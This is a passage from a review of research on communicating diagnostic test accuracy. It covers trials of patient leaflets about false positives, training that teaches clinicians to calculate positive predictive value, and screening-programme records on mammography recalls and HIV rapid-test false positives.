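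The average answers were 73% and 38%, about the same whichever text people had read. Participants therefore trusted the positive result too little, the opposite of the usual error in screening. The 73% is close to what Hamm and Smith's patients gave for six very different diseases. People who had no idea may account for part of the pull towards the middle, since a quarter of participants answered within two points of 50%.

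The texts did change how many people gave extreme answers. Of those who read the British text, 19.8% said that John's chance was exactly 0% or 100%, compared with 11.8% of those who read nothing and 5.8% of those who read the New Zealand text. When John's test was negative, 17.4% of those who read the British text completely rejected the idea that he should isolate, compared with 3.8% of those who read the New Zealand text. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the averages. People found the candid New Zealand text the hardest to understand, and they trusted the result slightly less after reading it (4.8 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale).

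When John's result was positive, nearly everyone thought he should isolate, and the wording made no clear difference. An estimate of 100% for the chance of disease was also close to the truth for John, but a woman who made the same estimate after a positive mammogram would be wrong by about 90 percentage points. The trial can't show whether the New Zealand text would help her. Since the averages did not change, I would guess that a general warning about errors makes some people less certain without telling them how likely the disease is.

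### Understanding accuracy and acting on it

*Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests* (Li, Kalra and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 226 Australian adults, randomly assigned to three groups in December 2022. One group read a plain-language sheet with rows of icons, based on an independent study of self-testing that found a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 99%. Another group read the manufacturer's leaflet for the same test, which gave 97.1% and 99.5%. The control group read nothing about accuracy. Everyone then imagined five situations and said whether they would stay at home.

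| Situation | Test result | No information | Manufacturer's leaflet | Plain-language sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, sore throat, loss of smell | Positive | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Day 4 of the illness, symptoms gone | Positive | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Day 6, well for two days, faint line | Positive | 71% | 80% | 77% |
| Symptoms after living with an infected person | Negative | 63% | 62% | 71% |
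| Symptoms after a dinner with infected guests | Negative | 49% | 59% | 63% |

Only the first three situations involve a positive result, and in all three the result was probably right. The plain-language sheet had its largest effect in the dinner party situation, where the negative result was quite likely to be false. Even there, the 13-point difference from the control group could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 2 points in the wrong direction to 30 in the right one. With about 75 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

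The sheet improved understanding. Of its readers, 57% could say what the specificity meant for people without the infection, compared with 24% of those who read the manufacturer's leaflet. Similar shares of the two groups remembered the figure itself (75% and 78%), so people can evidently remember that a test has a specificity of 99% without knowing what the 99% refers to. The sheet differed from the leaflet in both its figures and its design, so it is unclear which of the two improved understanding.

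After the dinner party, 53% of those who had read the sheet would avoid visiting vulnerable people, compared with 76% of the control group. Li and colleagues attributed this apparent harm to the questionnaire, because people who had already said they would stay at home saw no need to tick the box for avoiding visits. The share who would take neither precaution was 24% with the sheet and 20% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

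Li and colleagues did not study positive results that are probably false, but they suggest doing so next. If 1% of people without symptoms were infected, for example, about 34% of their positive results on this test would be correct.

### Can an explanation reduce worry?

In Japan, only about 2 in 100 women with a positive smear test turn out to have cervical cancer. In a Japanese trial, *Alleviating psychological distress associated with a positive cervical cancer screening result*, Isaka, Hori and colleagues (2021) gave women who were waiting for their smear a hypothetical result letter. About half, chosen at random, also got a leaflet that explained false positives, follow-up examinations and treatment, and stated outright that a positive result is not a cancer diagnosis. The researchers analysed the answers of 972 women.

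Among women with a positive letter, the share with high distress about cancer rose from 47% to 79% without the leaflet and from 44% to 60% with it. Nearly all would still go for further examination, 95% with the leaflet and 97% without, so there was little sign that the leaflet would keep women from coming back, as a service might fear if it told them that most positives are false.

Most of the letters gave the grade of the abnormality as an abbreviation meant for doctors, as some real Japanese letters do. Without the leaflet, 78% of the women with the lowest grade were highly distressed, as were 74% of those with the highest grade, which indicates cancer. The women evidently learned nothing from the abbreviations. The leaflet explained the grades, but distress still varied little between them, at 67% for the lowest and 61% for the highest. These figures are rough, since there were about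 70 women per grade. Even so, the leaflet seems to have reduced distress about as much in women with grave results as in those with mild ones. Isaka and colleagues didn't test whether the women understood their results better.

The Scottish bowel screening programme tests stool samples for blood and offers people with a high reading a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *The impact of hypothetical PErsonalised Risk Information on informed choice* (Digby, O'Carroll and colleagues, 2020) compared the programme's standard positive letter with one that gave the reader's chance of a cancer diagnosis within two years as 1 in 40, and with one that placed the reader in the "highest risk" group.

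| | "1 in 40" | "Highest risk" | Standard letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have the colonoscopy | 96.8% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Average anxiety (scale from 20 to 80) | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.8 |
| Found the information distressing | 19.1% | 24.0% | 29.6% |

The differences in anxiety were statistically significant, but those in distress were not. Digby and colleagues find the figures encouraging, but the trial doesn't establish that "1 in 40" is calming. People in the two risk groups each read three letters, for a high, a moderate and a low risk, and filled in the anxiety questionnaire once, at the end. The control group read only the bad news. The milder letters may therefore account for some or all of the lower anxiety.

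Plain language alone may do little to reduce worry. *Australian Women's Intentions and Psychological Outcomes Related to Breast Density Notification* reports a trial of letters telling women that they have dense breasts, which is unwelcome news but not a positive test. Of the women who read an existing official letter, 49.4% felt anxious, compared with 48.5% of those who read a simpler version and 14.2% of those who got no notice. About 24% of both groups who read a letter were confused about what to do, three times the share among women who got no notice, but more than 90% in every group felt informed. The Japanese leaflet may have worked better because it gave women a fact they lacked, whereas the simpler Australian letter only reworded the same news.

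### Positive, abnormal, higher chance

In the Scottish trial, one letter gave people's risk as 1 in 1,600, and the corresponding letter in the other group called the same risk "moderate". People who read "moderate" agreed more strongly that they would intend to have a colonoscopy, averaging 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for those who read the number. A reader can't tell from "moderate" that the risk is well under a tenth of a percent. However, "lowest risk" and "1 in 3,500" produced much the same answers.

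One participant wanted to hear yes or no and called the odds "just something else to worry about", while others who had been given labels asked for percentages.

The words "positive" and "abnormal" might have a similar effect in pregnancy. In *Adding qualitative labels to test results can create diagnostic momentum*, Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2006) ran a randomised survey in which women imagined a prenatal screening result and decided about amniocentesis, a follow-up test that carries a small risk of miscarriage. The title gives their conclusion, that a label meant to clarify the result can push women towards the next procedure. *A randomised on-line survey exploring how health condition labels affect behavioural intentions* covered conditions such as pre-diabetes. Naming the condition instead of just describing it changed people's intention to have more tests by 0.22 points on a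 ten-point scale, which could be chance. This survey concentrated on people with symptoms, which it notes earlier studies of labels had not done. People who already feel ill have a reason to want tests whatever the doctor calls the problem, so a label may affect them less than it affects healthy people.

Prenatal services now often speak of a "higher chance" result. *Discomfort in the Unexpected* reports interviews with and a survey of Australian clinicians, who described parents becoming upset as soon as they heard the phrase. Many of the clinicians still used the word "risk". The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether "positive" would have upset parents more. The alarm seems to fade. According to *Quantifying the psychological and behavioural consequences of a diagnostic label*, a systematic review, one study found that anxiety rose to clinical levels in pregnant women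 labelled as moderate or high risk, but returned to the normal range in both groups within three months.

Labels can also lead people to overestimate what a result means. In a British experiment, *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, 1,204 people each read one of six short descriptions of a positive antibody test, which shows a past infection. The descriptions said that such a result meant a lower risk of catching the virus again, but 14.5% of the readers took it to mean no risk.

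### Number formats

The largest review of how to present health figures is the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which covers studies that compared at least two formats among people without medical training. In its 2025 report *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues conclude that several formats change how likely an event seems and how people feel about it. One is "1 in X", so a patient may react differently to "1 in 13" than to "8 of 103". Another is a picture that shows only the affected people. For a positive mammogram, such a picture would show the 8 women with cancer but leave out the 95 with false alarms, which it is meant to explain.

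The team found only weak evidence on which formats patients prefer. In a commentary on the same review, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, it reached the conclusion stated in the title. *The effectiveness of a graphical presentation in addition to a frequency format* reports a controlled trial among women who sought advice about a family history of breast cancer. Adding a graph to the frequencies did not change their worry or anxiety, or how much those at little or no extra risk wanted to be screened.

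### Warning people before the test

A warning that most positives are false might work best before patients have a result to fear. One example is a German information brochure quoted by Hoffrage and Koller, which states that of 200 women who have a mammogram every two years for 20 years, 60 will need further examination at some point. Of these, 40 get the all-clear from that examination, 20 have a biopsy, and 10 learn that they have breast cancer. A woman who has read this knows before her first mammogram that five of every six women called back will not have cancer.

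Hoffrage and Koller present the brochure as a model but report no trial of it. They cite a Swiss study of 53 women in which the share willing to attend mammography fell from 68% to 11% after they were given clear figures on its benefit. The study had no comparison group, and the figures concerned deaths prevented, not false alarms. It suggests that facts given early can change decisions, though such a steep drop might worry people who run screening programmes.

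There is little evidence that warning patients beforehand makes a later result less worrying. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, a survey of people who read their results online, found that the odds of worry were 30% lower among those a clinician had counselled beforehand, but the confidence interval included both a large benefit and a moderate harm. The Japanese women read their leaflet after imagining a result but before having a real smear, so nobody knows whether its effect would have lasted the two weeks until the real letter came.

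### From intention to behaviour

Stated intentions tend to overstate what people do. In the Scottish trial, 93% of those who read the standard letter said they would have the colonoscopy, but in the screening programme, 77% of people with a positive result have one. Few of those invited to the trial took part, and nine in ten of those who did had been screened before, so they were probably keener than most. The trial therefore can't show whether telling people "1 in 40" would lead more or fewer of them to have a colonoscopy.

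In a trial of prenatal testing, researchers tracked which tests 710 pregnant women had. They gave about half of the women an interactive guide to the available tests and free testing, while the others got usual care. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), women with the guide understood the tests better and were much more likely to know the chance that their fetus had Down syndrome. About the same share in both groups chose screening alone (68.5% and 67.3%). Medical records showed that 5.9% of the women with the guide had an invasive diagnostic test such as amniocentesis, a smaller share than in usual care. Because the women with the guide also got free tests, the effect of the guide alone is uncertain, although free testing would more likely have increased the use of tests than reduced it.

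Records of what patients do after an explanation are rare in this literature. Ancker and colleagues judge the evidence that number formats change perceptions to be far stronger than the evidence that they change intentions or behaviour. *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?*, a review of interview studies, concluded that the best way to tell women about false-positive results was still unknown. A screening programme would be well placed to find out, since it already sends the letters and records who comes back.

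## Trials of training and displays for clinicians

Someone has to work out the PPV before a patient can be told it, and untrained doctors usually get it wrong. Researchers have either taught medical students and doctors to calculate it or given untrained doctors a different presentation of the test's accuracy. Both approaches raise same-day scores, but there is much less evidence about their later effects.

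### The mammography problem as a tree

Researchers most often teach students to draw a tree of counts. For the mammography problem, the student writes 1,000 at the top of a page and draws two branches down from it, one to the 10 women with cancer and the other to the 990 without. The student then splits each group by test result, the 10 into 8 positives and 2 negatives, and the 990 into 95 positives and 895 negatives. Finally, the student circles the two groups of positives, adds them to get 103, and divides 8 by 103 to get 7.8%.

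Textbooks more often print a probability tree, which has the same shape but shows percentages (1%, 80% and 9.6%) on its branches instead of counts. Readers still have to multiply along each path before they can compare the results.

A tree of counts is also quick to draw. A picture with one icon per woman would need 1,000 icons, and diagrams that show groups as areas fail when the base rate is tiny, because a slice of 0.1% is too small to draw or see.

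### Teaching the tree or the formula

German researchers ran the first comparisons of trees of counts with Bayes' formula in the early 2000s, with medical students and gynaecologists among the participants. The best known is *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), by the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer. Trees worked better in these early studies, but by widely varying margins.

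Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, repeated the comparison at two South Korean medical schools. They randomly assigned 231 students to watch a 15-minute video that taught either the tree or the formula. The students answered two questions before the video, five immediately after it and five more by email a month later. Most questions asked for a PPV, and each gave the facts as percentages and offered four answers. The last round added two problems from outside medicine, about faulty goods from a supplier and errors in tax returns.

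The table gives the average share of correct answers. About 60% of the students had already taken a class on test accuracy, and the lower rows show their results separately.

| Students and video | Before | Straight after | One month later | Non-medical problems, one month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, tree | 69% | 87% | 72% | 76% |
| All, formula | 69% | 86% | 68% | 71% |
| No earlier class, tree | 69% | 87% | 75% | 83% |
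| No earlier class, formula | 69% | 87% | 59% | 66% |
| Earlier class, tree | 68% | 87% | 71% | 71% |
| Earlier class, formula | 70% | 85% | 74% | 75% |

Both videos worked equally well on the day, but most of the gain had disappeared a month later. Part of the drop may be because the students answered the last questions at home without supervision and a quarter of them never replied. The study had no untrained group, so practice could also explain some of the rise straight after the video.

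The students started with a higher score than any other group in this literature. Korean medical schools are extremely competitive, and Kim and colleagues paid the participants. The multiple-choice format probably helped too. In the mammogram question, the correct answer was about 9%, and the wrong answers were the base rate (1%), the sensitivity (90%) and the sensitivity minus the false positive rate (81%). A student who knew only that a positive result raises a small chance of cancer to a larger but still small one could choose 9% without calculating. The students' notes showed no pure guessing, but doctors don't have four answers to choose from when they interpret a patient's result.

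Among students who had never taken a class on the subject, scores a month later were 75% with the tree and 59% with the formula. Kim and colleagues conclude that medical schools should teach the tree before the formula. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin. The percentages imply that only 35 and 31 such students answered the final questions, and the researchers decided to separate students by whether they had taken a class only after registering the trial. Among students who had taken a class and answered both opening questions correctly, the formula did better, at 85% against 77%.

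One reason may be habit, which also leads German students to convert counts back into percentages. After watching the tree video, 50% of the students with no earlier class drew trees, compared with 28% of those who had taken one. The formula video first explained the formula with a table of counts like the one for the 1,000 women, so both groups had seen counts. This may be why the gap between them was smaller than in the German studies.

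Just having heard of Bayes' rule seems to help little. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, business students who had heard of it did no better than those who hadn't.

### Trees save time

German family doctors have about five minutes per patient, so a correct method that takes ten minutes is of little use to them. Binder and colleagues (2021) timed 111 medical students as they each solved four problems, each in a different layout. The students could use a calculator.

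| Layout | Correct | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, text | 6% | 9 min 59 s |
| Percentages, tree | 22% | 5 min 47 s |
| Counts, text | 42% | 4 min 13 s |
| Counts, tree | 60% | 2 min 55 s |

Only about seven students solved the text with percentages, so the ten-minute figure is rough. The ranking is more secure, because the tree of counts was also fastest when wrong answers were included. Binder and colleagues combined speed and accuracy by dividing the median time for all answers by the share that were correct. This estimates how long a patient would wait if students tried the problem one after another until somebody got it right. The estimate was 4 minutes 53 seconds with a tree of counts and over an hour and a quarter with a text in percentages.

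These students received finished trees, and the study didn't test whether they would draw one themselves when a laboratory report gave them percentages. In Korea, half or more of the students didn't draw one, even minutes after a video had shown them how.

### Two tests in a row

A positive screening test usually leads to a second test, which a tree diagram can show with one more row of branches. In 2018 Binder and colleagues tried this with 388 medical students in Regensburg, using the example of a mammogram followed by an ultrasound scan. The scan finds 95% of cancers and gives a false alarm to 7.8% of women without cancer.

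The mammogram problem starts from 10,000 women, because with 1,000 the last row would contain fractions of a woman. Of these, 100 have cancer, 80 of them have a positive mammogram, and 76 of the 80 also have a positive scan. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram and 74 of those have a positive scan. So 150 women are positive on both tests, and 76 of them (51%) have cancer. The German screening programme finds a similar share among women who are still positive after a mammogram and a second test that needs no biopsy. In the other problem, which uses two HIV tests in a row, 100 of the 104 people who tested positive twice had the virus.

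In the first of two experiments, 15% of students solved the problems from a text with counts, and 47% solved them from a tree diagram with counts. Adding the text to the tree made no difference. When the problems used percentages, the tree barely helped, with 6% of students correct against 3% for the text alone.

The second experiment tested changes to the tree. Colouring the two branches that lead to the answer raised the share of correct answers from 47% to 67%. Deleting all the other branches did not help, perhaps because students could no longer see the whole group. A laboratory could print a coloured tree on its report, but a doctor who draws one has to know which branches to colour.

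A footnote told the students to assume that the two tests' errors were independent. When errors overlap, as they do for some pairs of HIV tests, the last row of the tree has to use the second test's false positive rate among people who falsely tested positive on the first, and someone must have measured that rate.

### Likelihood ratios and graphs

Many teachers of evidence-based medicine prefer the likelihood ratio (the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate), which expresses a test's accuracy as one number. The Australian guide *Moving beyond sensitivity and specificity* calculates a ratio of 5.9 (0.65 / 0.11) for an exercise stress test with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 89%.

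The guide describes this as a roughly sixfold increase in the patient's likelihood of heart disease, but warns that the ratio multiplies odds, not percentages. Multiplying a 30% chance by six would give about 180%, which is impossible. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, which the ratio raises to 17.7 to 7, or a 72% chance. With a rare disease, multiplying the percentage causes little error, because odds and percentages are then almost the same.

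Of the measures of test accuracy, doctors know the likelihood ratio least well. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) reviewed 24 studies in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* In one of them, 17% of French academic physicians could define the likelihood ratio, while 76% could define sensitivity. Likelihood ratios led to better estimates of the probability of disease than sensitivity and specificity in three studies, and to worse estimates in three others.

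The most striking result in their favour comes from Vermeersch and Bossuyt's *Comparative Analysis of Different Approaches to Report Diagnostic Accuracy* (Archives of Internal Medicine, 2010). Ataç and colleagues report that 8% of estimates were correct when doctors received sensitivity and specificity, 34% with the likelihood ratio and 73% with a graph. According to Whiting and colleagues, the study expressed the likelihood ratio in words, and the graph was a *probability-modifying plot*.

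Such a plot has the chance of disease before the test on the horizontal axis and the chance after the test on the vertical axis, with one curve for positive results and another for negative ones. For the mammogram, a doctor finds 1% on the horizontal axis, goes up to the positive curve and reads 7.8% on the vertical axis. Starting from 10%, the same curve gives 48%. A doctor can use one plot for every base rate but would have to redraw a tree for each.

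Medical journals rarely print this kind of plot. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*, a 2008 review of published test research, found it in one original study and five systematic reviews. The review also cautions that a single curve does not show how uncertain the accuracy figures are or whether they apply to the patient at hand.

A larger trial found a smaller benefit from the plot. Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, recruited 874 doctors through a British website. The doctors all read about Debbie, who had a 50% chance of having an invented disease called Green syndrome before she tested positive on a blood test with 60% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a likelihood ratio of 6. Random assignment determined whether they also got a plot, a tree of counts or a *nomogram*, a chart on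 which a ruler laid across two scales points to the answer on a third. They chose whether to treat Debbie, send her for a brain biopsy or leave her untreated.

| Display | Correct (86%) | Would treat | Would order a biopsy | Would not treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12% | 56% | 31% | 12% |
| Text and nomogram | 26% | 58% | 29% | 12% |
| Text and plot | 40% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| Text and tree | 35% | 64% | 27% | 9% |

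The likelihood ratio was very easy to use here. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 6 gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. Only 12% of the doctors given just the text reached that answer, so printing the ratio in a paper evidently isn't enough.

The tree showed 1,000 patients like Debbie, 500 of them with the syndrome. From it, 84% of the doctors correctly read that 300 patients with the syndrome tested positive. Barely a third then found the 50 false positives, added them to the 300 and divided 300 by 350. Patients and students get stuck at the same step, and colouring the branches makes it easier.

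### From a better estimate to a different decision

The displays also changed what the doctors said they would do. With the plot, the odds that a doctor would treat Debbie were about 1.5 times as high as with the text alone. The effect of the tree was nearly as large but could be due to chance. The plot's effect vanished once Ben-Shlomo and colleagues allowed for each doctor's estimate of the probability, which suggests that the plot worked by correcting that estimate. Doctors who would treat Debbie put her chance of disease at 81% on average, those who wanted a biopsy at 71%, and those who would leave her alone at 54%. All three averages were below the true 86%, so better information led to more treatment.

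For a healthy woman with a positive mammogram, the correction would instead lower doctors' estimates and should make them more cautious. The trial can't confirm this because it used only a starting probability of 50%. It also can't show that the extra treatment was right. According to AHRQ, the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on the disease, the treatment, and how much risk the doctor and patient will accept. Debbie's drug cost £30,000 and made 30% of patients lose their hair, so a doctor who knew that her chance of having the disease was 86% could still reasonably want a biopsy first.

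Whiting and colleagues also reviewed an earlier trial that asked doctors about a five-month-old girl who might have whooping cough. Giving the doctors the test's sensitivity and specificity, the figures journals usually print, did not change how they said they would manage her, whether or not the terms were defined. As in the other trial, doctors' decisions were related to their estimates, and those who thought the infection less likely were more willing to stop the antibiotic and send her home.

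All of these trials gave doctors the base rate, which doctors rarely have in practice. A doctor who reads the plot correctly but starts from the Istanbul doctors' base rate of 10% will still tell a woman with a positive mammogram that her chance of cancer is 48%. For screening, a card listing the base rate by age might do more good than a lesson in Bayes' rule, but no trial described here compared the two.

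Software can do the arithmetic, but it needs the same inputs as a clinician doing it by hand. A calculator that starts from a patient's own age and symptoms may still use a sensitivity averaged over all kinds of patients, even though the test may work better in some than in others. Language models can also explain the calculation. But the British study showed doctors a correct answer from ChatGPT, so it didn't test whether they would have noticed a wrong answer or a correct calculation based on a wrong base rate.

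Voluntary training also tends to miss the doctors who need it most. On the British website, doctors could take a short tutorial on diagnostic tests after answering the questions about Debbie, and 36% did. Those who had scored higher on a knowledge quiz were more likely to take it, as were those who felt more confident.

None of these trials recorded what doctors later told real patients or which tests they ordered for them. The closest evidence comes from undercover research at German HIV counselling centres, where sending out the first findings did not improve the advice. That research did not test training, though. A proper trial could use the same undercover method by training counsellors at a randomly chosen half of the centres and then sending the same undercover client to all of them.

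## What screening programmes record after a positive result

Most trials of explanations and training ask people about invented results, but screening programmes keep records of real ones. A programme that calls a woman back after a mammogram usually records which further tests she had, whether they found cancer, and whether she came to her next appointment. Researchers can therefore calculate the PPV directly from the records, without Bayes' rule. The records don't show what she thought the result meant, since clinics don't normally write down a patient's own estimate of her chance of cancer.

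### How many mammography recalls are false

Winstead's *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After False-Positive Mammogram Results* (US National Cancer Institute, October 2024) reports that about 10% of American mammograms lead to a recall for further tests, and that about 7% of those recalls lead to a cancer diagnosis. The second figure is close to the 7.8% in the mammography problem.

Other countries recall far fewer women. Voogd, Molnar and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, give figures for the south of the Netherlands from 2009 to 2019. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* covers the Australian state of New South Wales, and the table uses its figures for digital mammograms.

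| Per 1,000 mammograms | Women recalled | Of these, with cancer | Share of recalls that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 100 | about 7 | 93% |
| New South Wales | 60 | 7 | 88% |
| South of the Netherlands | 27 | 6 | 76% |

All three find six or seven cancers per 1,000 mammograms, but American clinics recall nearly four times as many women as Dutch ones. The comparison is rough because the Dutch programme invites women every two years from the age of 50, while many American women start in their forties. But the base rate can't explain much of the gap, because the number of cancers found is so similar. Most of it must come from the false positive rate, which depends partly on how suspicious a shadow has to look before the radiologist recalls the woman.

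A high threshold can leave some cancers undetected. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* reports on about 900,000 Dutch mammograms. For every 1,000 mammograms, between one and two women were diagnosed with breast cancer after a clear result and before their next mammogram was due. When the researchers reviewed the earlier images, they judged that about a quarter of these cancers had been visible.

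A woman's first mammogram is the most likely to cause a false alarm. In the same Dutch records, 14% of women recalled after a first mammogram had cancer, compared with 31% of those recalled after a later one. First mammograms found only slightly more cancers (7.3 per 1,000, compared with 6.2) but caused many more false alarms (about 45 per 1,000, compared with 14). Radiologists probably find a first mammogram harder to judge because they have no earlier one to compare it with. In New South Wales, there were 120 false alarms per 1,000 first mammograms and 42 per 1,000 later ones. A letter that gave every recalled woman the programme's average PPV would therefore overstate the chance of cancer for women recalled after a first mammogram.

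These differences accumulate over a lifetime of screening. *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* reports 147 false positives between the ages of 50 and 69 for every 1,000 Norwegian women who started screening at 50. That is well below the American estimates for just ten years of annual screening.

### How long the worry lasts

Researchers agree that a false alarm worries people while they wait, but disagree on how long the worry lasts. The systematic review *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening* found that anxiety and distress rose for about two weeks to a month after a screening test. The rise was greater in people with unclear or false positive results, and the review found no long-term effects. Voogd and her co-authors, citing other studies, write that anxiety and a lower quality of life often last for more than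 a year after a false positive mammogram.

Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers ask about anxiety. *The half-painted picture*, a review of the mental health effects of cancer screening, cites a lung cancer trial of 2,812 participants in which those with false positive results were no more anxious at one or six months than those with negative results. But most participants had their result by one month and all had it by six, so the trial could have missed a good deal of worry in between.

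The length of the wait also varies. Most women with a suspicious mammogram have more images within a few weeks and learn that they are well. Others hear that a finding is "probably benign" and that they should come back in six months, then perhaps six months after that, and again a year later. Diana Miglioretti, who led the American study that Winstead describes, had a false alarm of this kind herself and called it "quite stressful to have the lingering thought". An average over all women with false alarms would mostly reflect those who got the all-clear within weeks, and could hide a smaller group who worried for a year or more.

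Not everyone reacts badly to a false positive. *Patient-reported outcomes associated with cancer screening* describes a study of women under 60 with a family history of breast cancer. A month after screening, women called back for what proved to be a false alarm reported more positive psychological effects than those with a clear mammogram, but the difference had gone by six months. The reviewers suggest that the extra tests reassured them.

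### Who comes back for the next mammogram

In surveys, nearly everyone who has had a false positive says they are glad they went for screening. Miglioretti and her colleagues checked whether women go back for more screening. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) covers 3.5 million mammograms taken between 2005 and 2017 from about a million American women without breast cancer. They counted a woman as returning if she had another screening mammogram between 9 and 30 months later.

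| Result of the mammogram | Returned for screening |
|---|---|
| Negative | 77% |
| False positive, more images within a few weeks | 75% |
| False positive, biopsy | 67% |
| False positive, repeat mammogram in six months | 61% |
| Advice to repeat in six months, after two screenings in a row | 56% |

The most common kind of false alarm, which ends after a few more images, made almost no difference to whether women returned for screening. Women asked to come back in six months were the least likely to return, though the researchers had expected this of women who had a biopsy. This advice lowered the return rate by 20 to 25 percentage points for Asian and Hispanic women, compared with about 16 for women overall.

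These figures probably overstate how many women stopped having mammograms. A woman whose doctor schedules follow-up mammograms at 6, 12 and 24 months may have no reason to book a routine screening within 30 months. The researchers also note that some women may have gone to clinics outside the study.

Voogd and colleagues used Dutch records to follow 12,878 women for three years after a false alarm, and they also looked for mammograms the women had in hospital.

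| Tests after the false alarm | Returned to the programme | Returned, or had a mammogram in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 84% | 91% |
| Needle biopsy | 76% | 92% |
| Surgical biopsy | 70% | 94% |

Women who had a biopsy were less likely to return to the programme, but the gap disappears when hospital mammograms are included. If American women behave the same way, some of the 10-point drop after a biopsy reflects a change in where and why they have mammograms.

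Women were also less likely to have any further mammogram if the false alarm came at their first mammogram (89%) rather than a later one (92%). The difference by past attendance was larger. Of the women who had already skipped two or more invitations, 70% had another mammogram of either kind, compared with 93% of those who had never skipped one. Voogd and colleagues had no comparison group of women with clear mammograms, so they can't say how many of the women who dropped out would have done so anyway. *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result*, a study in Bologna by Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues (2021), has the same limitation. In that study, 80% of 4,847 women returned.

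*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later review, cites population data in which a false positive lowered the return rate by only about 3%. Women who didn't return had about three times the odds of an *interval cancer*, one found between screening appointments. Part of this increase follows from the definition, since screening can't find a cancer in a woman who doesn't attend.

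Skipping later mammograms is a worse choice after a false positive than after a clear mammogram. In a Swedish study of almost 500,000 women, *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result*, 11.3% of women with a false positive developed breast cancer within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of women without one. "False" means that doctors found no cancer at the time, but the woman's base rate at her next mammogram is still higher than other women's.

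None of this shows what the women understood. One woman may stay away because she has decided that mammograms are unreliable, another because she can't face a second scare, and a third because she has moved house. Jennifer Croswell of the National Cancer Institute, who was not involved in the American study, thinks that some women find the experience too unpleasant to risk repeating. That is plausible, but the researchers had no information about reasons. The records also don't distinguish between a woman who returns calmly, knowing that most recalls are false, and one who returns believing that she has had a narrow escape.

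### HIV tests in a trial of preventive drugs

Mammography programmes differ in so many ways that the effect of the base rate on the PPV is hard to isolate. An HIV prevention trial came close to isolating it, because random assignment determined which participants had a lower base rate.

Ndase, Celum and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency of False Positive Rapid HIV Serologic Tests*, report on a trial of 4,747 couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV and the other did not. Two thirds of the uninfected partners took a daily pill that prevents infection, called pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), and the rest took a placebo. Both groups had two different rapid HIV tests every month, and a laboratory checked every positive. At 266 of the 99,009 monthly visits, at least one rapid test was positive. The laboratory confirmed the result for 99 of these visits, found it to be false for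 155, and got conflicting results from its own tests for the other 12.

| | Preventive drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | 65,945 | 33,064 |
| Visits with a positive rapid test | 159 | 107 |
| Confirmed | 40 | 59 |
| False | 110 | 45 |
| Unresolved | 9 | 3 |
| PPV | 25% | 55% |

The paper's discussion gives 59 as the number of confirmed results among people taking the drugs, but its table shows 59 for the placebo group.

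False positives were about equally common in the two groups, at 17 per 10,000 visits with the drugs and 14 with the placebo. Confirmed infections were less common with the drugs, at 6 per 10,000 visits compared with 18. The tests worked no worse for people on the drugs, but fewer of them were infected, so a positive result was less than half as likely to be right. The same will happen in any successful prevention programme that keeps testing people. Clinic staff who don't expect this might conclude that their test kits have gone bad.

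Requiring both rapid tests to be positive removed most of the false alarms. The result was false in 147 of 182 visits (81%) when only one test was positive, and in 8 of 84 (10%) when both were. The laboratory's confirmation was also imperfect, since more thorough testing in the United States failed to confirm 3 of the 99.

False positives also tended to recur in the same people. Only 60 participants accounted for all 155 visits with false positives, so 95 of those visits were repeats. Whatever triggered the test in these people probably persisted from month to month, so repeating the same test would have been a poor check. A record of their past false positives would have been very useful to a counsellor.

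Most positives were true in a study of African women with a much higher rate of infection. Morrison, Batting and colleagues (2024), in *True and False Positive HIV Point of Care Test Results*, analysed 48,234 visits by 7,730 women in four countries, who took two rapid tests every three months. About 4% of the women caught HIV each year. Of the 508 visits with a positive rapid test, 412 (81%) were true positives. False positives occurred at 0.2% of visits, about the same rate as in the drug trial.

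The interval between tests explains part of the difference. Someone who is tested every month has had only a month to become infected since the last test, so the base rate at each test is lower. If the women in the second study had come every month, they would have made three times as many visits and had roughly the same 412 infections. At the same false positive rate, there would have been about 288 false positives instead of 96, and the PPV would have fallen from 81% to 59%. More frequent testing finds infections sooner, but each positive result is less likely to be correct.

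### People treated for HIV they did not have

Some people act on a false result before anyone corrects it. In the study by Morrison and colleagues, two of the 62 women with false positives took HIV drugs. One was pregnant and took them for two months until further tests showed she was not infected. The other tested positive on both rapid tests, started treatment at another clinic, and stopped when the researchers sent that clinic her results. Staff also advised two women to stop breastfeeding, but neither did.

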